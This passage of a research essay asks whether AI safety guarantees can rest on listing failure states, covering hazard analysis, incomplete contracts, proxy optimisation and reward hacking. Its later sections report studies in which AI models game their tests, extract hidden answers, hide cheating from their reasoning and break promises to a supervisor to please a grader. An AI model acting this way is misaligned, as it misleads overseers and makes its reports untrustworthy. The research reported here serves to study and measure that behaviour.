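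A finite list can cover infinitely many cases. The failure set "x ≤ 0", for example, covers infinitely many collisions in three symbols. The argument that a list can't be complete therefore needs a stronger premise, that no finite set of usable categories covers everything that matters. "Something goes wrong" covers everything, but it isn't usable because a car can't detect it. McCarthy's problem makes this premise plausible but doesn't prove it. People keep finding exceptions, and nobody has a way to test whether they have found the last one. McCarthy's remedy was to let a machine assume that the only obstacles are those it has reason to believe exist, and withdraw its conclusion if it learns of another. This lets the machine act, but it is a version of the closed-world assumption, and the machine may learn of the other obstacle too late.

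The words in the list cause a different difficulty. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in the 1940s that most everyday concepts have an "open texture": however carefully people define them, a case may turn up that the definition doesn't settle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are unsettled for the cases they haven't foreseen. If they didn't foresee the toy car, for example, they haven't decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's enjoyment.

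This is a more serious problem for a safety guarantee than a long list of exceptions. The real failure set, F*(t), depends on people having an answer for every state. If Hart is right, they don't yet have an answer for some states, so the written list has no fixed set to match. For example, people may agree that a robotaxi blocking an ambulance is harmful without having decided how much risk the robotaxi should take to move out of the way.

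Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to put this in mathematical form. Let O be the true answer to the question of whether something is harmful, and let I be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is beforehand. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, and a specification that gets 90 percent of both the harmful and the harmless cases right removes about 0.53 bits. Young's theorem is that

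I(O; I) < H(O)

for any outside concept that is ambiguous or depends on context.

The theorem gives the argument less support than it appears to. The two sides are equal when the specification settles every case, so the strict inequality restates the disputed claim that it never does. The theorem also measures uncertainty about which states are harmful, whereas a guarantee needs the written failure set to contain every harmful state. A specification that forbade every state would meet that need without reducing the uncertainty at all.

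### When listing stops being worth it

Even if people could write a complete list, they might have good reason not to. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem in contracts for decades, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply that research to AI. One of their examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties wouldn't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, though neither exception is written down. People leave such terms out because they don't think of them, because drafting takes effort, because a court couldn't verify the facts, or because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallel reasons for gaps in reward functions, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely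 unavoidable.

It can be rational to stop looking for hazards while a lot of danger remains. Suppose a system has 500 unlisted hazards, each with a 0.4 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident during the system's life, and that finding and removing one hazard costs $50,000. Removing a hazard saves $40,000 on average, so a company that counts only these costs will leave all 500 in place, although it should expect two accidents. If each accident cost $1 billion, removing a hazard would save $4 million on average, and the company should keep looking. The economic case for stopping weakens as the stakes rise. It also weakens when a system optimises hard for an incomplete goal, because a theorem on omitted goals shows that even a small gap can then cause large losses.

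Incomplete contracts usually work because the parties don't rely on the text alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room and paying them for each box. If a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom supply an implied term, and the worker expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if the vase breaks. A robot that gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breakages will ignore the vase. Adding "avoid breaking vases" to its instructions isn't enough either, because the boxes might contain medical equipment needed so urgently that breaking a vase would be justified.

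Since the paper appeared in 2018, language models have learned a great deal about such customs from human writing. One planning the robot's route would probably avoid the vase without being told. This makes the robot safer, but a formal guarantee still covers implied terms only if someone states them in the specification.

### Closing the domain and limiting the damage

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to list every failure state by restricting the conditions a system must handle. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes a sensor that must report a measurement at fixed intervals, with limited noise and drift, as long as its surroundings stay within stated bounds. Its designers know exactly what it is supposed to do. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers may also constrain the world to match their models. For example, they can put a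 factory robot in a locked cage and fit a switch that cuts the power when the gate opens. They then don't have to list everything a visitor might do near the moving arm, because no visitor can get near it. The guarantee depends on the cage and the switch, which an inspector can check.

A city street is much harder to close, and closing some uses of AI would defeat their purpose. The essay gives the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company. Its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify in advance what it should do in each situation. The essay also questions whether a list of prohibitions would help. A capable system would find loopholes if it followed only the letter of the list, and if it followed the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

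The worry about loopholes is reasonable, but the claim about the spirit of the list goes too far. People who share a rule's purpose still disagree about how it applies, and a longer text can settle some of these disagreements in advance, much as court decisions could settle whether roller skates are vehicles. A reader of the essay also made the fair point that engineers could still make systems highly reliable on narrower tasks. The essay's author compared this to making a car robust on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h, which is better than nothing but inadequate if people will later drive it fast in cold rain.

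Physical limits can protect against harms that nobody has named. Young proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does, just as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar practice in nuclear plants, where protection systems enforce limits on a few quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. Engineers don't need to foresee every fault in the core if all the dangerous ones show up in those measurements.

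The Cruise crash provides some evidence for this approach. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin. The software didn't identify the cause, but it detected the wheel slip and stopped the car. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres instead of 6. A simple check for wheel slip therefore reduced a harm the designers hadn't listed.

The crash also shows the weakness of physical limits. At 12 km/h, the car had about a sixth of the kinetic energy it had when it hit her, yet the dragging still did serious damage. A speed limit low enough to prevent that would have made the car useless as a taxi. Many other harms need hardly any energy, so a limit on force would not stop a system from recommending the wrong medicine or publishing a password.

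Another objection comes from economics, where Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that unforeseen contingencies need not matter if people can forecast their possible payoffs. Suppose a firm orders a product that nobody can yet describe, but both sides know it will be worth either $100,000 or $20,000 to the buyer. They can write the contract in terms of those values and add the description once the product exists, provided the contract gives both sides a reason to report the value truthfully. Under Maskin and Tirole's assumptions, the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe the product in advance.

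Safety planners can similarly prepare for the size of an accident without knowing its cause. A hospital can plan for 50 casualties whether they come from a fire or a train crash. But people who haven't imagined an accident may also be poor at forecasting how bad it will be. Maskin and Tirole's contract also settles payments after the event, which can make up for a disappointing product but not for a death.

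### How engineers look for missing hazards

Engineers look for hazards systematically, using methods that turn a description of the system into a long series of questions. Each method can be complete relative to that description, but each has its own blind spots.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and trace the effects on the rest of the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from calculating such risks, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

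FMEA is good at finding single faults. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to a failure to deal with the hazards of a fault in one sensor, which is the kind of fault FMEA examines. But FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss a single cause that disables several components together. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their cables apart. FMEA is also of little help with accidents like the Cruise crash, in which the parts work as designed but the design is inadequate.

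Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an accident back to its causes. *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that engineers always start with a "TOP event", look for its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes, and then break those causes down further. The tree can reveal combinations of faults that FMEA overlooks, but it doesn't help engineers find top events that nobody has named.

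A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, examines deviations from what the designers intended. A team takes each section of a plant and combines quantities such as flow and temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as". For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could stop the coolant and what would happen next. With 50 sections, four quantities and seven guide words, there are 1,400 combinations, though some make no sense. The guide words prompt people to consider events they wouldn't otherwise think of, but HAZOP depends on the plant drawings and on the team's understanding of the design. If the design intent is itself dangerous, a search for deviations from it can miss the danger.

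System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. One reader of the essay on high-reliability engineering gives a simple example: if lightning mustn't hit a device, the state to prevent is being outside in a thunderstorm. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For each command they ask when it would be dangerous

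- not to give it,
- to give it,
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Applying these questions to "pull over after a collision" comes close to identifying what went wrong in San Francisco. Not pulling over may block an ambulance. Pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car or next to it, and pulling over too early means moving before a remote operator has seen the video. These answers are easy to give afterwards. STPA prompts analysts to consider when the command would be dangerous, but they still have to think of the person under the car.

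STPA can find hazards in systems whose parts all work, but it can't find a loss that nobody names at the start or an influence left out of the diagram. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer and so encourage people to build on the flood plain, until the average yearly damage is larger than before. An analyst who drew only the river, the dam and its operators would have left out the people deciding where to build.

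Testing can reveal hazards that nobody has listed. The essay on high-reliability engineering describes tests in which engineers shake, heat or irradiate a spacecraft component and record far more than whether it passes. They compare the measurements with their models' predictions, and a mismatch shows that something is missing from a model, even if nobody yet knows what. Such tests cover only the conditions that engineers create, which they also have to choose from a list.

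### How well people notice a gap

All these methods depend on someone noticing what is missing from a list or diagram. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this, using a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three of the six named branches removed.

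Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have counted them under "other". College students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "other" and a combined 39 percent to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Without those three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. The table gives the results that Slovic and colleagues report, along with those for professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

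| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | Expected after removal | Actual after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, but their figures show a somewhat larger difference than that suggests. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "other", compared with 16 percent for the students. Expertise seems to have helped, although only 29 mechanics took part across the two versions. Even with years of experience in the subject, the mechanics failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

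In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete tree may therefore make an accident seem less likely, as well as leaving out some of its causes.

The experiment measures how people judge someone else's diagram, and engineers who build their own tree as a team may do better. It is also unclear why people missed so much. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: that missing causes don't come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that the result depends on how credible the tree is. The last would make the error fairly sensible, since people might expect an official-looking diagram to include the main causes. Reviewers of a professional hazard analysis have the same reason to trust it.

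### Putting a number on the unknown

If a list is bound to miss something, engineers can try to estimate how much. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. They were responding in part to critics of a large study of nuclear reactor safety, who said that the real list of scenarios was infinite and that they worried about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that this couldn't settle whether to build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. That is true, but some analyses may leave out more scenarios than others. A new kind of reactor probably has more unknown scenarios than a coal plant.

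Kaplan and Garrick's solution was to add one more category, s_{N+1}, for every scenario not already on the list. This makes the list logically complete. It also gives unlisted scenarios an explicit probability that people can debate, instead of the zero that the closed-world assumption implies. They estimate this probability with Bayes' theorem, updating a prior belief on the evidence that no scenario in the new category has happened yet.

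Suppose an analyst starts by giving equal probability to unlisted accident rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. The plants then run for a combined 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. If the true rate is φ per year, the chance of this is e^(−1000φ), which is 0.005 percent for the highest rate, 37 percent for the middle one and 90 percent for the lowest. After the update, the analyst gives these rates probabilities of about 0, 29 and 71 percent, and the average estimate falls from about 1 accident in 270 years to 1 in 2,800. The record nearly rules out the highest rate but only weakly distinguishes the other two, so their relative probabilities still depend heavily on the analyst's initial guess.

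When an unlisted accident happens, the analyst adds it to the list, so the calculation always counts zero accidents in the "other" category. An industry that has had 30 surprises gets the same count as one that has had none over the same period, although the analyst can allow for past surprises in the prior. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to estimate the frequency of unlisted scenarios, but not the damage they would do.

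The Good–Turing estimate uses the surprises directly. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a robotaxi company has recorded 400 anomalies and sorted them by kind, and 30 of them are the only example of their kind. The estimated probability that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is

30 / 400 = 7.5 percent.

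To see why, suppose we remove one of the 400 reports at random and show it to someone who has only the other 399. It will look new to that person only if it is one of the 30. The next real anomaly is in almost the same position, so it has about a 7.5 percent chance of being a new kind. At that rate, the chance of at least one new kind in the next 40 anomalies is about 96 percent (1 − 0.925⁴⁰). A company with this record shouldn't claim that its list of anomalies is complete.

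The estimate depends on how people sort the reports. It is 100 percent if every anomaly counts as its own kind and zero if all of them count as "sensor trouble". It can't include anomalies that nobody noticed or recorded, and it doesn't indicate whether the next surprise will be a scratched door or a person under the car. Most importantly, it assumes that the next anomaly comes from the same mixture as the last 400. If the company moves into a city with snow or sends its cars onto faster roads, the true figure could be much higher than 7.5 percent.

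## What an omitted goal costs when a system optimises

Leaving something out of a goal is more dangerous when a system optimises, because optimisation tends to sacrifice whatever the goal doesn't mention. Suppose a building's specification covers the temperature and the heating bill but not fresh air. An ordinary thermostat switches the boiler on and off and leaves the ventilation alone. A program that searches for the cheapest way to hold 20 °C will close the vents, because cold outside air costs money to heat and the goal includes no penalty for stale air.

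### A model of the missing goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this idea into a theorem. They describe the state of the world, s, by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Utility, U(s), measures how good the state is for people and rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if it meets a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes can't all keep increasing forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

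People give a robot a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes, for much the same reasons they leave gaps in contracts. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot behaves.

Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the final state left an omitted attribute, such as air quality, above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource, and spend that on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then be higher, so the supposed final state wasn't the best one for the proxy.

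This happens even if the robot isn't hostile, and regardless of which attributes people forgot. But the theorem doesn't show how much people lose. If they care little about the missing attribute, or if its minimum is tolerable, the result may be acceptable.

### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

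Suppose the service starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), in that order, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The table shows one path the optimiser could take.

| State | Proxy (first two) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first improvement requires no sacrifice, because the starting state uses only 80 of the 100 units of attention. After that, the service gives up some diversity and well-being, but people still gain until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state. The proxy can rise another 41 percent from there, but utility falls throughout. The final step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 1 percent and lowering utility by 12 percent, because revenue and engagement now take a lot of attention to increase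 and there is almost no diversity or well-being left to give up.

A manager who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout. A manager who also surveyed users halfway, at (5, 5, 5, 5), would have good evidence that the proxy worked. Other optimisers might take a different path, but maximising the sum of the first two attributes always ends in the last row.

### When the loss has no limit

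The loss in this example is modest because well-being and diversity can't fall below zero. Suppose instead that well-being can be negative, and that a service has just two attributes, revenue r and well-being w, with r + w at most 10. Utility is 4√r + w, so each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before. The service starts with no revenue and a well-being of 10, for a utility of 10. If it optimises only revenue, utility first rises to 14 (at r = 4), then falls back to 10 when revenue reaches 16 and well-being reaches −6.

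The final result depends on how low well-being can go:

| Minimum well-being | Final revenue | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.6 |
| −90 | 100 | −50 |
| −9,990 | 10,000 | −9,590 |

When a goal leaves out something people value, they still end up better off than they started if the minimum is zero, but the omission is ruinous if the minimum is very low.

Theorem 2 generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, and any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, full optimisation will end at or below that level if one of the missing attributes can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact. Here that means roughly that changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns usually have this effect. If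 every unit of revenue were worth exactly 1, the condition would fail, and utility would stay at 10 however much well-being was traded for revenue.

So "arbitrarily bad" describes what can happen across all the worlds the theorem covers. In any one world with a fixed minimum, the loss is finite and may be zero.

### Which real systems fit the model

The assumption that utility rises with every attribute is mostly harmless, since an engineer can measure quiet instead of noise. The assumption of a shared resource limit is stronger, because some goals don't compete and some help each other. A delivery company that cuts its fuel use to save money also produces less exhaust, even if nobody measures exhaust. The model excludes such cases because every attribute in it uses resources that could have gone to the others.

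The theorem also applies only if the system keeps optimising to the end. If the recommendation service had stopped at a proxy of 10, it would have reached the best state. This is a good argument for goals that a system can finish, which Dalrymple and colleagues require of a safety specification. But 10 is the right place to stop only because of diversity and well-being, so designers who have forgotten those attributes can't work out the stopping point from the proxy.

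Recommendation services fit the model fairly well. Screen space given to one video can't go to another, and companies keep adjusting their rankings to raise measures of engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that the gap between such measures and what people value contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction. But users can leave and staff can change the ranking, which limits the loss, and updating the proxy often enough can restore its value. A program that schedules warehouse shifts also fits, since it can cut workers' rest to raise output, but a law on breaks sets a minimum amount of rest. The braking car hardly fits, because once it has stopped in time there is nothing more to optimise.

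The worst case is probably a capable AI agent that is trying to raise a score, with wide access to money and computers and little supervision. It could keep finding new things to sacrifice for a higher score, and few of them would have a legal or physical minimum.

### Small errors in a complete goal

A goal that includes everything that matters can still lead to bad outcomes if one number in it is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that count a step towards a goal as valuable in itself.

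Suppose a farm robot works in rounds of 100 days. One day of ploughing costs 1, the harvest is worth 100, and the other days are worth nothing, so a full round yields 99, or 0.99 a day. To encourage the robot, a designer replaces the cost of ploughing with a reward of 5, only a twentieth of the value of the harvest. A full round now scores 105, or 1.05 a day. But if the robot can plough every day, it scores 5 a day without ever harvesting, while the farm loses 1 a day.

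Marklund and colleagues prove that in an example like this, even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst possible outcome if the real reward is large and rare enough. The danger arises when a system can rarely repeat the valuable event but can easily repeat the step that leads to it, which is undesirable in itself. Their proof covers only an environment with three states, though they expect the problem to be much more common.

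### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed the problem with proxies long before this. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government tries to use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The law covers several different mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2018. Suppose a robotaxi company judges safety by how seldom its cars brake hard:

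- The car with the best record last month was partly lucky, so choosing it also selects for luck (regressional).
- Fewer hard stops usually mean better driving, but a car that never brakes hard will hit the child who runs into the road (extremal).
- Fitting weaker brakes reduces the number of hard stops without making anyone drive more carefully (causal).
- A contractor whose pay depends on the number may switch off the sensor (adversarial).

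The recommendation service is closest to the extremal case, since its proxy tracked the goal well until the optimiser pushed it to extreme values. Better measurement helps when a high score is partly due to luck, but it does little to stop a contractor who can tamper with the sensor.

### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise by any method and for any length of time. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

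J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth 1 to the owner instead of 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. A plan that scores higher than another must clean at least one more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to its worth, and skipping the kitchen takes away at most 1.

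This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. If it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it earns 0.5 on average from both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The same holds if the choice is limited to policies that score close to the maximum. If the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist, but they may be hard to find.

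Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy alone can almost never provide a guarantee, but they acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. For example, a robot that maximises the two-room proxy will never choose the coin toss. It will clean the attic and the bedroom every time, which is a decent result.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what an engineer would worry about. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice, is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than that policy. With a minimum of zero, the two-attribute service's proxy would not be hackable, since the service starts at 10 and ends at 12.6.

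Experiments suggest that failure is common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of these cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed.

### AI models that exploit their tests

Large language models now show similar behaviour on a wider range of tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the grading program checks only the format of the answers. The model exploits this if it invents an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. In another, a sales agent can reach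 its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited their tasks at least some of the time in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was far larger in the coding settings (301 percent) than in the others (43 percent), perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

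The models in that study are now old, but newer ones do it too. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It had detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

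Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The cheating rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

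These rates can't be compared because each group defined cheating differently and chose tasks with different opportunities to cheat. They also come from tests, many of which the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show that the behaviour is widespread, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Models that side with the grader

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model aims to do what people intended or what its grader, the program that scores its work in training, will reward. The behaviour looks the same whenever the grader rewards what people intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believed.

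Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

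Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that the task required. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told the grader rewards completion | Told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise close to 87 percent of the time. The large change therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though the model also learned from the same documents that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. The model could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward.

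Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model favoured the grader's preferred style more when documents said that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred a different one. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing information from documents.

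They also tested a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when another group trained it on coding tasks. On short programming problems, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect varies a lot.

This is some of the best evidence that training can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval, but it has limits. The trend over time comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure, and they had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results.

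### Incomplete goals and ignored goals

Some of these failures come from an incomplete goal, while others occur even though the system had enough information to infer what people wanted. Skalse and colleagues describe a racing game in which an AI-controlled boat went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. The game's score was the AI's only information about the goal, so a score that rewarded progress along the course might have fixed the problem. The recommendation service is similar because its proxy leaves out well-being.

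In the AISI tests, by contrast, the rules were clear, and some of the shortcuts the models took were explicitly forbidden. The late version of o3 had also learned what the leadership wanted, so stating those wishes more clearly would have added nothing. In one transcript it wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then decided to break its promise because the grader would check only whether the code passed its tests.

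Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to show whether an omission caused the behaviour. They added an instruction to each task forbidding the exploit they were looking for, which should have stopped the behaviour if an omission had caused it. The instruction nearly stopped it in the sales setting, but the rates fell only a little in the coding settings. One setting is ambiguous, however, because the task is to write code that passes every test when one test is wrong, and this could reasonably be interpreted as a request to pass the wrong test too. The experiment also overstates the benefit of better specification, since the researchers knew which exploit to forbid and an ordinary user usually wouldn't.

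A formal proof that a system pursues its stated goal would rule out cases in which the system ignores that goal, but it would not protect attributes that the goal leaves out.

The first failure can also lead to the second. A grader that rewards code for passing its tests, no matter how, is an incomplete specification. Training against it may produce a model that later ignores complete instructions, which would explain why exploits became more common after reinforcement learning. Better graders should therefore help prevent this habit, even if better instructions don't stop it. But they may not remove it once a model has learned to seek high scores from the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model also scores well under a perfect grader, so further training would not correct it.

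## Whether failure states are easier to specify than goals

Engineers can accept that no written goal includes everything people value and still defend a safety guarantee, because the guarantee requires only a set of failure states, which may be much easier to specify. Nobody could write down everything a family wants from a kitchen robot, but the whole family would agree that it mustn't burn anyone. A rule that keeps hot pans a metre away from people would do much to prevent burns.

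### The case for specifying failures

Bajcsy and Fisac base this defence on a distinction between values and needs. Values are things people would like more of, so a system should optimise them. Needs are critical because violating one can do unacceptable and often irreparable damage, so Bajcsy and Fisac model them as hard constraints that must hold at every moment. They define safety as the continued satisfaction of people's critical needs. For example, a passenger's wish for a quick, smooth ride is a value and arriving uninjured is a need, so a car can misjudge the kind of ride the passenger wants and still be safe.

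Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of specifications that helps to show how little this defence requires. The table's middle column gives their eight levels, and the right-hand column applies them to the kitchen robot.

| Level | Form of the specification | For the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Training to cook, with no safety rule |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | A panel watches it cook |
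| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't hurt anyone", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | No pan above 60 °C within a metre of a person |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks linking some terms to the world | The same rule, with a network deciding what counts as a person |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people check | Hundreds of such rules, each with a human auditor |
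| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties that are hard to formalise | No action that harms anyone, with a mathematical definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Also what to cook, and when to leave the kitchen alone |

The defence does not need a specification anywhere near level 7. Control engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for example to keep a drone inside a permitted region. Dalrymple and colleagues add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a short formula can state that a car must not touch anything, even though nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph.

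One of the paper's co-authors later answered its critics along the same lines, arguing that the aim is to state which parts of the state space a system may enter in a particular setting, not to specify human preferences in full. Engineers specify performance separately, so the system's task is to reach its goal while staying out of the failure set.

The argument has three premises:

1. In a given setting, the failures take less writing than everything people want.
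2. People agree about failures more than they agree about goals.
3. Engineers who are unsure can forbid too much, and the system will still be safe.

If these claims are true, engineers can write a failure set that contains every state people would count as a failure, even though they could never write the complete goal.

Calling something a failure doesn't make it easier to define, because anyone can restate a goal as a set of failure states. "Keep the family healthy" becomes "never enter a state in which someone in the family is unhealthy", which is just as vague. The argument that failure states are easier to specify therefore holds only for failures that are simpler than the goal.

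### How far people agree about failures

People agree about the worst outcomes. Hardly anyone would want a robot to cause physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism or psychological harm, to use Bajcsy and Fisac's examples. But people disagree about the details, which a robot needs.

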